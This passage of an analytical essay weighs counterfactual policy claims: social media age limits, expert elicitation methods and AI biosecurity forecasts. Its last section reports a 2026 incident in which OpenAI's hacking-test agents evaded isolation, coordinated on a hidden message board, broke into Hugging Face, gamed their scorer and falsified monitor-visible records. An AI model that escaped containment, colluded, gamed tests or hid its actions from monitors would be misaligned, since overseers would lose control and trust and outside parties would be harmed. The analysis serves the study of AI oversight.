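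An American limit in 1998 would have started with weaker tools, since nobody could then estimate a user's age from a selfie. The 1998 law also bound a general website only if it actually knew that a user was a child, which gave companies a reason not to ask users their age. On the other hand, a limit in place from the start would not have had to remove children from platforms they already used, as Australia's did, and companies would have had less money to fight it.

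### What would have replaced the time?

Three months into the Australian rule, children were messaging more and playing online games slightly more often. More were also using Pinterest, which the rule does not cover. Neither eSafety nor Barnes and colleagues found a shift to AI chatbots. Depending on age group, 25–39% of the teenagers Barnes and colleagues surveyed said they spent more time on outdoor play and recreation, and 4–9% said they spent less.

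These replacements are probably less harmful than heroin was for people who lost access to OxyContin. If Facebook harmed teenagers by encouraging them to compare themselves with a whole peer group, private messages between friends should do less harm. Some children would still have lost something, because a few in eSafety's survey said they found it harder to communicate or felt less connected. Others kept using the platforms without their own account, and a child who watches YouTube while logged out also loses any protections that YouTube applies to teenagers' accounts. Most children reported little or no change in well-being, but so few had stopped using the platforms that this is weak evidence about what stopping would do.

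### How much of the rise could a limit have prevented?

The Melbourne and Australian figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose 40% of Americans aged 13 to 15 would have used social media for more than two hours a day, a figure invented for this example. Suppose also that cutting a heavy user back to under an hour lowers the risk of depression by the 6.3 points in the Melbourne figures, and that this age group had the same seven-point rise as teenagers in general.

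| Heavy users whom the limit cuts back | Benefit lost to replacements | Fall in depression, in points | Share of the rise prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | None | 2.5 | 36% |
| Half | None | 1.3 | 18% |
| One in five | None | 0.5 | 7% |
| One in five | Half | 0.25 | 4% |

For the benefit to be at least a tenth, the limit would have to cut back about 28% of heavy users, even assuming nothing harmful replaces the lost hours. Australia's accounts fell by a fifth in three months, and time online probably fell by less. The table could overstate the benefit, because some of the Melbourne gap may reflect differences between children rather than an effect of social media. It could also understate the benefit, because a limit that empties a whole class's group feed may help light users too. The claim is plausible for a well-enforced limit and unlikely for one that relied on stated ages. These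 figures assume that Congress had adopted the limit.

Design rules avoid part of the compliance problem, because a rule that covers every user does not require a platform to know anyone's age. Their effect is harder to judge. The college study found harm from Facebook before it had a feed, endless video or phone notifications, so rules against those features would not have prevented that harm, though they might have prevented any harm the features added. The companies could have measured that added harm, since they routinely test new features on randomly chosen users, but outsiders rarely see the results.

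### What the companies knew

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked internal research about Instagram. On a 2019 slide, company researchers wrote that the app made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. The figure came from girls who already felt bad about their bodies, one in three of whom said that Instagram made them feel worse.

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in a case brought by a young woman who had used Meta's Instagram and Google's YouTube since childhood. The same week, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled the public about how safe its platforms were for children. Both companies said they would appeal.

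These findings mainly concern who is to blame. The New Mexico case depended on what Meta told the public, so the state could win without showing that Instagram had raised the rate of depression. The Los Angeles jury found that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in one woman's suffering, but a verdict about one person can't be used to estimate the effect on millions. The leaked slide is only modest evidence of causation, because any app with millions of unhappy users would collect many such complaints, whether its average effect was large or small.

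The slide also came too late to support a rule in 2012. It supports a narrower claim, that regulators would have had a reason to act two years earlier if Facebook had published the research in 2019. Even that claim depends on governments moving faster than they did, since Australia passed its law three years after the leak.

### Social media as an analogy for AI

People who want early rules for AI often cite social media. In a 2023 newspaper essay, Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin called social media humanity's first contact with AI, and said humanity had lost. Vykhrest, who worked on safety at TikTok and is now a research fellow at the French Center for AI Safety, draws more practical lessons in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* (2025). She argues that AI companies should assess risks before launch, because adding safety afterwards is "exponentially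 costlier and less effective", and that they should publish test results and monitor for unexpected harms.

Platforms in Australia have struggled to remove children who already had accounts, which fits Vykhrest's point about cost. This does not show that an early rule would have worked, because no country tried one. Vykhrest also warns that governments acting in a crisis wrote bad laws, such as Germany's "excessively blunt" law on illegal online speech.

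Her case for transparency has better support. The survey data that Braghieri and colleagues used ended in 2008, but their paper appeared in 2022. To find out when most colleges had joined, they had to search archived copies of Facebook's front page. If regulators had required the company to share its launch dates and usage figures, researchers could have used them to estimate the effect on students years earlier, possibly before most teenagers had smartphones. An AI company that releases a product in stages could record the same information from the first day.

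## Structured expert judgment: estimating what no comparison can show

No country set a minimum age of 16 for social media in 1998, so there is no such country to compare with the others. Similarly, no record shows whether refiners would have turned to alcohol or to something worse if they had lost access to lead in 1925. When documents and comparisons can't answer a question, an analyst can still ask people who know the subject for estimates, but the value of those estimates depends on how the analyst collects them.

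### Why an informal panel proves little

Suppose a campaign group invites ten specialists to a meeting, and they agree that an early rule would have prevented a harm. Because the group chose them, they might well have agreed whether or not the claim was true, so their verdict is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. Junior members may have deferred to famous ones. "Would probably have helped" may mean a 55% chance to one member and 95% to another. Nobody knows how often any of them has been right before.

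Inviting more people helps less than it seems to, because experts who read the same studies tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, the average of n experts is only as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten experts provide about as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred provide just under 2. The answer also depends on which experts are chosen. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) reports that professional science bodies have reached different conclusions about social media and teenagers, so a campaigner can usually find one that supports their position.

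### Delphi

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds. Each expert first gives ratings and reasons. The organisers then show everyone the group's answers and reasons, and each expert may revise. This repeats until the answers settle or the planned rounds run out. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, give two reasons for using the method: anonymity reduces the influence of status and conformity, and sharing the experts' reasoning resolves disagreements caused only by misread definitions.

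Experts in a Delphi study can agree by the end and still be wrong. They can move towards the group's average without learning anything, and those who disagree most may drop out. Many Delphi studies also collect single ratings, which don't show how unsure each expert is.

### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues wrote *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol* for conservation and natural resource management, but the steps suit any quantity. Experts investigate the question and answer it privately. They see each other's anonymous answers and discuss them with a facilitator, who asks them to share evidence and clear up ambiguities but does not ask them to agree. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the organisers combine the estimates mathematically.

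For each question, the expert gives the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess, and finally says how confident she is that the truth lies between the two extremes. The extremes come first because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it.

Because experts choose their own confidence levels, the organisers stretch or shrink each range to a common level, often 80%:

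adjusted lowest = best − (best − lowest) × 80 / confidence

adjusted highest = best + (highest − best) × 80 / confidence

Suppose an expert estimates the share of American refiners that would have switched to alcohol within ten years of a ban on lead. Her lowest estimate is 20%, her highest is 60% and her best guess is 30%, and she is 50% confident that the true share lies within her range. Her adjusted range runs from 14% to 78%. The organisers can then average the panel's ranges and best guesses, usually giving everyone equal weight.

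### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who have shown they can estimate well. *Expert Elicitation* explains that, alongside the questions of interest, experts answer calibration questions (also called seed questions) from their own field. The true values are known, but the experts must not know them.

For each question, the expert gives three numbers, which she thinks have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being above the true answer. These numbers divide the possible values into four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. The table shows where the true answers to ten seed questions fell for two imaginary experts.

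| Range | Expected, out of ten | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% value | 0.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Between the 5% and 50% values | 4.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Between the 50% and 95% values | 4.5 | 1 | 5 |
| Above the 95% value | 0.5 | 4 | 0 |

Eight of the ten answers surprised expert A, although she had set her outer limits to contain nine in ten. The analyst measures the mismatch with this statistic:

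2 × N × Σ s × ln(s / p)

N is the number of seed questions, s is the share of answers that fell in a range, p is the share expected in that range, and the sum runs over the four ranges. A range with no answers adds zero. For expert A, the result is 20 × (0.4 ln 8 + 0.1 ln 0.222 + 0.1 ln 0.222 + 0.4 ln 8), or about 27. For expert B, it is about 1.5.

The *calibration score* is the probability that an expert whose ranges were exactly right would, by luck, do at least as badly as the expert being scored. The analyst calculates it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is only an approximation with ten questions. Expert B scores about 0.7 and expert A about 0.000005.

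An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an *information score*, which rewards narrow ones. For each question, the analyst marks out a span that covers every expert's answers, with a margin at both ends, and calculates:

Σ p × ln(p / r)

Here r is the share of the span that each of the expert's four ranges takes up. If the span runs from 0 to 100, expert A, who answers 30, 40 and 50, scores 1.15, and expert B, who answers 10, 50 and 90, scores 0.04. The analyst averages these scores over the questions.

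An expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by their information score, or zero if calibration falls below a cut-off. If these information scores are typical of the two experts and there is no cut-off, A's weight is about one four-thousandth of B's, although her answers look far more precise. The analyst uses the weights to average the experts' probability distributions. Hanea and Nane call the method fairly demanding in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*.

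### Do the weights improve the answers?

Analysts have compared Cooke's weights with equal weights in 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015. Cooke's weights did better on the seed questions in all but one study, but this comparison is biased toward them because analysts used the same questions to set the weights and to test them. In a fairer test, analysts set the weights using some of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. Cooke's weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about one time in a thousand if the two methods were equally good.

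Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) measured how much each method improved on averaging the experts' middle estimates. Cooke's weights gave a 43% improvement, and an equally weighted average of the experts' full distributions gave 29%, so two thirds of the gain came from asking for ranges and combining them properly, without scoring the experts.

Critics can fairly object that Cooke helped to run these tests of his own method, and that every test used seed questions, because people rarely learn the answers to the questions of interest. Hemming and her co-authors, who tried performance weights in an ecological case study, leave decision-makers to judge whether the extra time and effort are justified. Seed questions are useful even if the analyst weights everyone equally, because the answers can show that a whole panel is as overconfident as expert A.

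### Climate and armed conflict

Researchers argued for years over whether droughts and heat make civil wars more likely, and nobody can rerun the past century with a steadier climate. In *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict*, Mach, Kraan and colleagues (2019) tried to find out what experts could agree on. They listed about 65 scholars and invited 12 who covered a range of disciplines and past conclusions, of whom 11 accepted. Two participants wrote in New Security Beat that the panel included the most vociferous opponents from earlier disputes.

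The experts read a briefing book, and then each had an interview of six to eight hours. The interviewers asked about extreme possibilities before best guesses, and asked the experts to explain how they might be wrong. The panel then met for two days, and afterward each expert could revise their estimates. This process is close to the IDEA sequence, but it had no seed questions.

Each expert estimated how much of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the last century was related to climate. The best estimates ran from 3% to 20%. Every expert's range from the 1st to the 99th percentile included 10%, but ranges that wide overlap easily. All agreed that other causes, such as poverty and weak states, mattered much more.

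On average, the panel thought climate had substantially raised the risk in 5% of conflicts so far. They put the probability of a substantial increase at 13% if the world warms by about 2°C and 26% at about 4°C. Individual answers for 4°C ranged from 10% to 50%. The panel also gave a 67% probability that large investments in tackling the known causes of conflict could have reduced the climate-related risk so far, and a 57% probability that they could do so in a world 4°C warmer.

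The climate scientist Mike Hulme, in *Climate, armed conflict and the problem of attribution slippage*, welcomed the study but objected to its central question. The experts had to consider climate in general, which includes natural droughts and El Niño as well as warming caused by people, so their answers don't show how much conflict lower emissions would have prevented. Hulme is asking for the same clarity as Levy, because imagining a century without human-caused warming is very different from imagining one without droughts. Hulme also conflates two questions when he reports the 5% average with the range of 3% to 20%.

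The panel's independence is also limited, because the experts reviewed the interview questions in advance and co-wrote the paper. Without seed questions, nobody knows how accurate their estimates are. The experts also depend on a literature that, as Mach and colleagues acknowledge, has concentrated on places where climate led to conflict and neglected those that stayed peaceful. Careful interviewing cannot remove this selection on the outcome.

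### A consensus on smartphones

*A consensus statement on potential negative impacts of smartphone and social media* (Capraro, Globig and colleagues, 2025) reports how more than 120 researchers judged 26 claims drawn from Jonathan Haidt's *The Anxious Generation*, using a Delphi process with four surveys. In the first survey, the experts said whether each claim was probably true, which way the evidence pointed and how strong it was. A review team then summarized the evidence on each claim. In the other three surveys, the experts rated the accuracy of each summary from 1 to 5, and the team revised the summaries between rounds in response to criticism. The published agreement figures count ratings of 4 and 5 as agreement and leave out anyone who answered "I don't know".

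These figures measure agreement with a summary of the evidence, not with the claim itself. On the claim that an enforced minimum age of 16 would benefit teenagers, 104 of 111 experts (93.7%) agreed with the summary, which said the evidence was insufficient to support or challenge the claim. In the first survey, over 56% had said the rule would probably help and fewer than 21% that it would not, so most of the experts believed in a benefit that nearly all of them agreed had not been demonstrated.

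Haidt and his chief researcher used the study to argue for action in After Babel's *New Study Finds Most Experts Share Concerns About the Effects of Smartphones*. They wrote that whether to act depends on the standard of proof a decision-maker chooses. That is a fair point about whether a rule is worthwhile, but it adds no evidence that the rule works. One reader replied that many of the claims are easy to agree with because they say "can", just as chocolate can cause allergic reactions but rarely does.

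The psychologist Ruben Arslan raised a more serious problem in the comments on After Babel. In the first survey, many experts reported that replicated field studies supported particular claims, but the review team later found no such studies for many of those claims. Because the existence of such studies can be checked, this was an accidental seed question, and many of the panel got it wrong.

Critics also complained about who took part. In Freethink's *How consensus can undermine science*, the psychologist Christopher Ferguson, who left the panel, says the organisers began with a list of about 250 experts and ended with just over 100. He says some stayed away because Haidt's name appeared on the invitations. Capraro and colleagues report some evidence that critical experts were more likely to drop out. They also acknowledge that well-known sceptics, including Candice Odgers, are missing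 from the author list, though all had been invited. They reply that the remaining panel held varied views and that they addressed the critics' comments in later rounds.

The experts Ferguson interviewed disagreed about the process. Rachel Kowert thought it focused too much on proving Haidt's claims, while Mark Coulson found it "extremely inclusive". Another version of the paper, *A collective review on some potential negative impacts of smartphone and social media use*, has a more cautious abstract, which states that the panel found insufficient evidence for most of the other claims.

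The missing experts could have changed the result substantially. About 110 people answered each question about beliefs, so 56% is about 62 people. If the 140 others on Ferguson's list of 250 had all doubted the age limit, support would have been about 25%, and if they had all favoured it, about 81%. The true figure is probably not at either extreme, but more careful voting by the 110 cannot narrow that range.

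### Answers that nobody can check

Weather forecasters learn the next day whether it rained, but nobody can check an expert's estimate of how many cases of depression an age limit in 1998 would have prevented. The expert therefore gets no feedback on the estimate and can't be scored on it. Ordinary seed questions, which test experts on facts with known answers, help only partly, because someone who knows the blood lead levels of the 1970s may still be a poor judge of what a ban in 1925 would have achieved.

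A partial remedy is to choose seed questions that closely resemble the counterfactual. The analyst finds similar interventions whose effects researchers have already measured, and asks the experts to estimate those effects before they see the results. For an age limit, the experts could predict how much teenagers' daily use fell in a country whose survey is still unpublished. For prescription forms, they could predict the change in deaths after a state adopted a similar rule. Unpublished results are best, because memory and hindsight bias would distort estimates for well-known cases.

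The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies ways to improve predictions, has tried something similar for AI and biological weapons. A nonprofit called Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had the large language models of mid-2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the results: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions).

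| Share of novices who completed all three main tasks | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected the models to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no significant difference. Virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the least accurate forecasts. The groups were small, so their ranking could be partly luck, but an analyst who relied on credentials would have given the virologists the most weight.

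Scoring the forecasters did less to settle how likely a human-caused epidemic was. Parry and colleagues had also asked for the probability that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3% overall and 0.18% among the 15 forecasters who had predicted the trial most accurately. After the forecasters learned the trial's results, the overall median fell to 0.2%. Someone can judge laboratory skills well and still be wrong about how many people would want to cause an epidemic. Scoring also works better for the effect and compliance links than for adoption, because researchers have measured what many rules did but seldom how close a legislature came to passing one.

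### How much would AI safeguards cut the risk?

Before the trial, the Forecasting Research Institute had asked about safeguards directly. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes its survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who estimated the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths.

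| Scenario | Median expert's estimate of annual risk |
|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with named safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were protections against prompts designed to bypass a model's rules, and a legal requirement that sellers of made-to-order DNA screen customers and orders. The scenario also required companies to keep the most advanced models closed, so that nobody could download and alter them. Together, the measures removed about 90% of the added risk.

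This prevention claim names specific actions, which is a clear strength, but it assumes that governments will adopt the safeguards and companies will obey them. If there is only an even chance that both happen, and the risk otherwise stays at 1.25%, the expected risk is about 0.8% and the expected reduction is half as large.

The experts have a mixed record on questions with known answers. Most thought AI would not match the virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model matched them by April 2025. In the Active Site trial, a different panel overestimated how much models of that period would help novices at the bench. Experts may therefore underestimate how soon models will get high test scores and overestimate how much practical skill those scores bring. We can't tell from these mistakes whether the experts are right about the safeguards.

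In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to estimate the probability of catastrophic harm from each of 24 kinds of AI risk by 2030, first if organisations added no new safeguards and then with "pragmatic mitigations". Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. Without new safeguards, the experts put 18 of the risks above 10%. With the mitigations, five stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed above 5%.

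For competition between AI developers or states, the average estimate without new safeguards was 16.6%. With safeguards it was somewhere between 5% and 10%, which implies the experts expected the safeguards to cut this risk by 40% to 70%. But "pragmatic mitigations" is much vaguer than a legal duty to screen DNA orders, and experts may have imagined different measures. A loss of $100 billion is also a far lower threshold than a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues caution that their figures represent "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

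*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends asking experts smaller questions. Researchers model the steps that lead to a harm and choose about five test tasks of increasing difficulty for each step. Experts receive past incidents and base rates, and use IDEA's four-part question to estimate how much an AI system that can do each task would change that step. An estimate for one step is easier to check against later evidence than an estimate of the total, and errors in it are easier to find.

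Such exercises need many hours from people who understand both AI and a field such as virology, and few people do. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes interest in using AI systems as substitute experts, along with worries that nobody has validated them for this purpose. The same seed questions could test an AI system, but only if the answers could not have been in its training data. A model trained on reports of the Active Site trial would score well on questions about it without being any better at judging the safeguards.

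## The Hugging Face break-in: would California's vetoed AI bill have prevented it?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that works through a task by itself, running programs and using tools. Two years earlier, Governor Gavin Newsom of California had vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive AI models. The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, says the veto was a mistake.

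OpenAI has published a dated account of the warnings it received, and outside researchers have read the agents' recorded reasoning. But the records that would show whether a law could have changed OpenAI's decisions are still private, so any estimate has to be a wide range.

### The warnings and the break-in

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of 898 exercises called ExploitGym. It switched off some safeguards so the results would show the models' full ability, and ran the tests in an environment meant to keep the agents off the internet. Most of the agents involved used a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part.

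| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left messages for one another during training, then reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed both in late May |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network during a hacking test | Traced an alert to the test, but on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Caused an outage in an internal service they had taken over | Took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses they had found and rebuilt it |
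| 7 July | Started new hacking tests | Allowed the tests to resume |
| 8 July | Regained internet access | Did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19–20 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's own research systems | Investigated a new alert, linked it to Hugging Face and stopped the tests |

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, which did not yet know that its agents were responsible, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data.

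Two researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, shared an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring software worked, because they believed it checked how they had found their answers. OpenAI's version of the software did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

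Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. There were 198 exercises, 22% of the 898, that no OpenAI model had solved, yet those made up 93% of the exercises the agents discussed on the board. An agent stuck on an unsolvable task had more reason to look for a way to cheat.

### Who claims what

Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports Wiener's view that Newsom should have accepted the original bill. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), after the veto Newsom convened the working group that wrote the California report on frontier AI. He then signed SB 53, a narrower law that Wiener also wrote. The state said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

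The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) supports the state's reading. Developers must report a "critical safety incident", and most kinds involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously hurts more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. One other kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Some agents tampered with records of their own work, but METR found that they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people.

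In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta said poor security practices had made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The suit relies on state law against unfair and unlawful business practices (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it then obstructed the investigation.

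In August, before the suit, OpenAI attributed the break-in to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", including impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. The agents had also exploited previously unknown software flaws in an environment OpenAI had tested. But OpenAI conceded that it had missed warnings. Its technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the summary OpenAI published the same day, says they "should" have.

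Wiener's claim implies that a law would have changed the outcome, while Bonta's is about what OpenAI had reason to expect, so the state could win its case even if SB 1047 would have made no difference.

### Was it "entirely foreseeable"?

By 5 July, OpenAI's staff had collectively seen agents reach the internet without permission, use a message board and take over an internal service. These observations came before the break-in, so they do not depend on hindsight. They gave OpenAI strong grounds to expect that agents would try to get online again once the tests resumed.

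OpenAI had weaker grounds to expect that hundreds of agents would attack another company for days. In May, agents in an unrelated training run had used other people's accounts to write data to Hugging Face. That made an attack on the company easier to foresee only if staff knew about it before July, and investigators may have found it only afterwards.

The knowledge was also scattered. The responders on 27 June understood that agents were using a message board, but OpenAI says this was not apparent to the leaders who handled the July outage. This does not excuse OpenAI, because a company is responsible for passing warnings on, but it may mean that no single person had enough information to predict what followed.

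*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published in Planned Obsolescence by one of METR's investigators, is good evidence that the attack was hard for informed outsiders to foresee, but she had not seen OpenAI's alerts from May and June. The 80 losses of control that the state alleges would be better evidence of whether the attack was foreseeable, if most of them came before July and resembled this one. "Entirely" is probably too strong a word for the attack on Hugging Face, but about right for another escape onto the internet.

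### What SB 1047 would have required

The claim to test is that the agents would not have broken into Hugging Face if Newsom had signed SB 1047 in 2024. The table is based on the text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

| Provision | Would it have applied to the July tests? |
|---|---|
| Cover models that took over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train | Very probably |
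| Before training, be able to shut down promptly and write a safety protocol | Yes |
| Before use, assess the risk of critical harm and add safeguards | No, because evaluation was exempt |
| Do not use a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No, for the same reason |
| Hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2026 | Yes, but the first audit might not have finished by July |
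| Report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours | Yes |

The bill covered a model only if it passed both the computing and cost thresholds. OpenAI has described the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but no published figure gives its computing power or cost. The cost threshold could have excluded some models that passed the computing threshold. Suppose a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. Reaching 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, or $139 million. At $1 an hour, the same training costs $69 million, and the bill no longer applies. A leading model in 2026 probably used far more computing power than the minimum, so it would have passed at either price.

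OpenAI may also have built the research model by further training an existing one. The bill treated the result as a new covered model if that training used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost over $10 million. It also covered some smaller modifications, though its wording was unclear about cheap ones.

The bill's strictest duties applied before a developer used a model for anything "not exclusively related to" training or reasonable evaluation, and the break-in happened during an evaluation. California could have argued that a hacking test with safeguards off and weak isolation was not a "reasonable" evaluation, but it would have made that argument in court, after the break-in. The duties that applied before training had no such exemption.

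The bill defined critical harm as mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage from certain cyberattacks or crimes by a model, or harm of comparable severity. Nobody has published a figure for Hugging Face's losses, but four copied code collections and limited private data are unlikely to come close to that threshold. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care against critical harm, so OpenAI could have met that duty without planning for a break-in of this size. Still, a company that planned for a $500 million cyberattack by its own model would probably have thought about how to isolate its hacking tests.

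An auditor might have noticed that OpenAI's monitoring did not cover these tests. But the bill would have required audits only once a year, so one that started in autumn 2026 would have complied. The state agency responsible for auditing rules would also have had until January 2027 to issue its first regulations.

**Shutdown.** The bill required developers to be able to stop training and to stop every copy of the model they controlled. OpenAI could do this only imperfectly. It stopped the hacking tests on 20 July, but it took until 23 July to shut down all work involving that family of models, and staff found another copy running on 29 July. Being able to stop faster would not have helped on 27 June, when staff looked into the alert and decided that stopping was unnecessary. That decision is strong evidence that the obstacle was judgment rather than the lack of an off switch, so it counts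 against the claim that a shutdown duty would have worked by itself.

The bill would also have required developers to describe the conditions under which they would shut a model down. If OpenAI had listed "agents reach the internet without permission", staff would have had a written reason to stop in May. But a full shutdown meant stopping everything at once, so a company would have had good reason to reserve it for emergencies much worse than the June alert.

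### The 72-hour report

The reporting duty is the part of SB 1047 most likely to have helped. It covered incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, such as a model acting on its own initiative or the critical failure of a company's controls. Unlike SB 53's duty, it applied even if no one had been hurt.

The late May escape, the June alert and the July outage might each have required a report. OpenAI would probably have decided that the June alert did not, since its staff did not think the test should stop. The outage was harder to dismiss, because responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. The responders opened a security incident on the evening of 5 July, so a report would have been due on the evening of 8 July. By then the agents were back on the internet, and they first got confidential data out of Hugging Face's servers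 early on 11 July. The attorney general would have had less than three days to read the report, understand it and ask a court for an order.

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, so even if the outage had counted as one, the report would have been due on 20 July, a week after the break-in ended.

The reporting duty could have worked better inside OpenAI. To decide whether an incident is reportable, someone has to collect the facts and take them to senior staff and lawyers. That process might have connected the May observations with the July outage before the tests resumed. A violation that harmed someone else's property could have led to a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, which is at least $10 million for a covered model.

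But SB 53 already required OpenAI to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models that get around oversight inside the company. OpenAI was subject to that law and still missed the connection. SB 1047's written protocol would have overlapped with this framework, so any benefit would have had to come mostly from the shorter reporting deadline, the audits and the larger role for the attorney general.

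### How likely is Wiener's claim?

Wiener's claim is about what would have happened if Newsom had signed the bill, so the adoption link is 1. The low and high values below are judgments based on the evidence above.

| Link | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| The law survives until July 2026 and covers the model | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| OpenAI applies its protocol or reporting process to the early warnings | 0.25 | 0.60 |
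| As a result, it halts the tests or isolates them properly before 11 July | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| The agents do not carry out a similar break-in after a restart | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| All four | 0.03 | 0.26 |

The bill would probably not have prevented the break-in. The upper estimate, a one in four chance of avoiding it, is not trivial, but it assumes that OpenAI's lawyers would have read the reporting duty broadly and that its researchers would have accepted a delay.

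Reversing the veto would be a fairly small change to history compared with a 1925 ban on leaded petrol, because both houses had passed the bill and it needed only Newsom's signature to become law. But Newsom had considered and rejected the bill, and Pho notes that eight of California's members of Congress had taken the unusual step of intervening against it. By Levy's criteria, the analyst has to explain what would have outweighed that pressure.

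### No internet access during tests

OpenAI thought it had already cut the tests off from the internet. According to its report, they "did not have direct internet access", but the agents got online indirectly, through other systems that the tests were allowed to use. A rule against direct access would therefore have changed nothing.

OpenAI has since adopted a stricter version, which bars high-risk tests from reaching the internet directly or indirectly and enforces this with two separate sets of network controls. An agent with no connection at all could not have broken into Hugging Face, but the isolation may not have been complete. These agents found several unknown flaws within weeks, and in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers warn that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

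The stricter rule would have had a 41% to 81% chance of preventing the break-in if OpenAI had adopted it before the tests resumed on 7 July. This range assumes a 60% to 90% chance that OpenAI would have found and closed every route it knew how to look for, an 80% to 95% chance that the agents would not have found another, and an 85% to 95% chance that OpenAI would have kept the restriction afterwards.

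Collingridge thought there might never be a moment when people know enough and can still act easily. If OpenAI had one, it was the two days between the outage and that restart. Staff had already taken the compromised service offline, and nobody outside the company depended on the tests. They could have left it offline, but they fixed the weaknesses they had found and brought it back because agents used it to install software. OpenAI removed the service from this environment altogether after 20 July, so leaving it offline was practical. Removing it two weeks earlier would have caused some delay while staff supplied the software in another way.

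### Faster monitoring and halting

OpenAI already used AI systems to read some models' written reasoning and flag dangerous behaviour, but these monitors did not run on the July tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

That claim probably overstates what a monitor would have done at the time. OpenAI used what it had learned from the incident to make the system better at spotting this kind of behaviour, then tested it on the same incident. The early comparisons of Cooke's weights had the same flaw. METR could not check OpenAI's claim because the effectiveness of safeguards was outside the scope of its investigation.

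Agents also falsified parts of the record that a monitor would read. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, whereas OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see. These accounts are hard to reconcile, but the difference may matter little here because the falsified entries METR saw were small trials and the agents did not alter their reasoning. Many of them wrote openly that they were acting outside their task.

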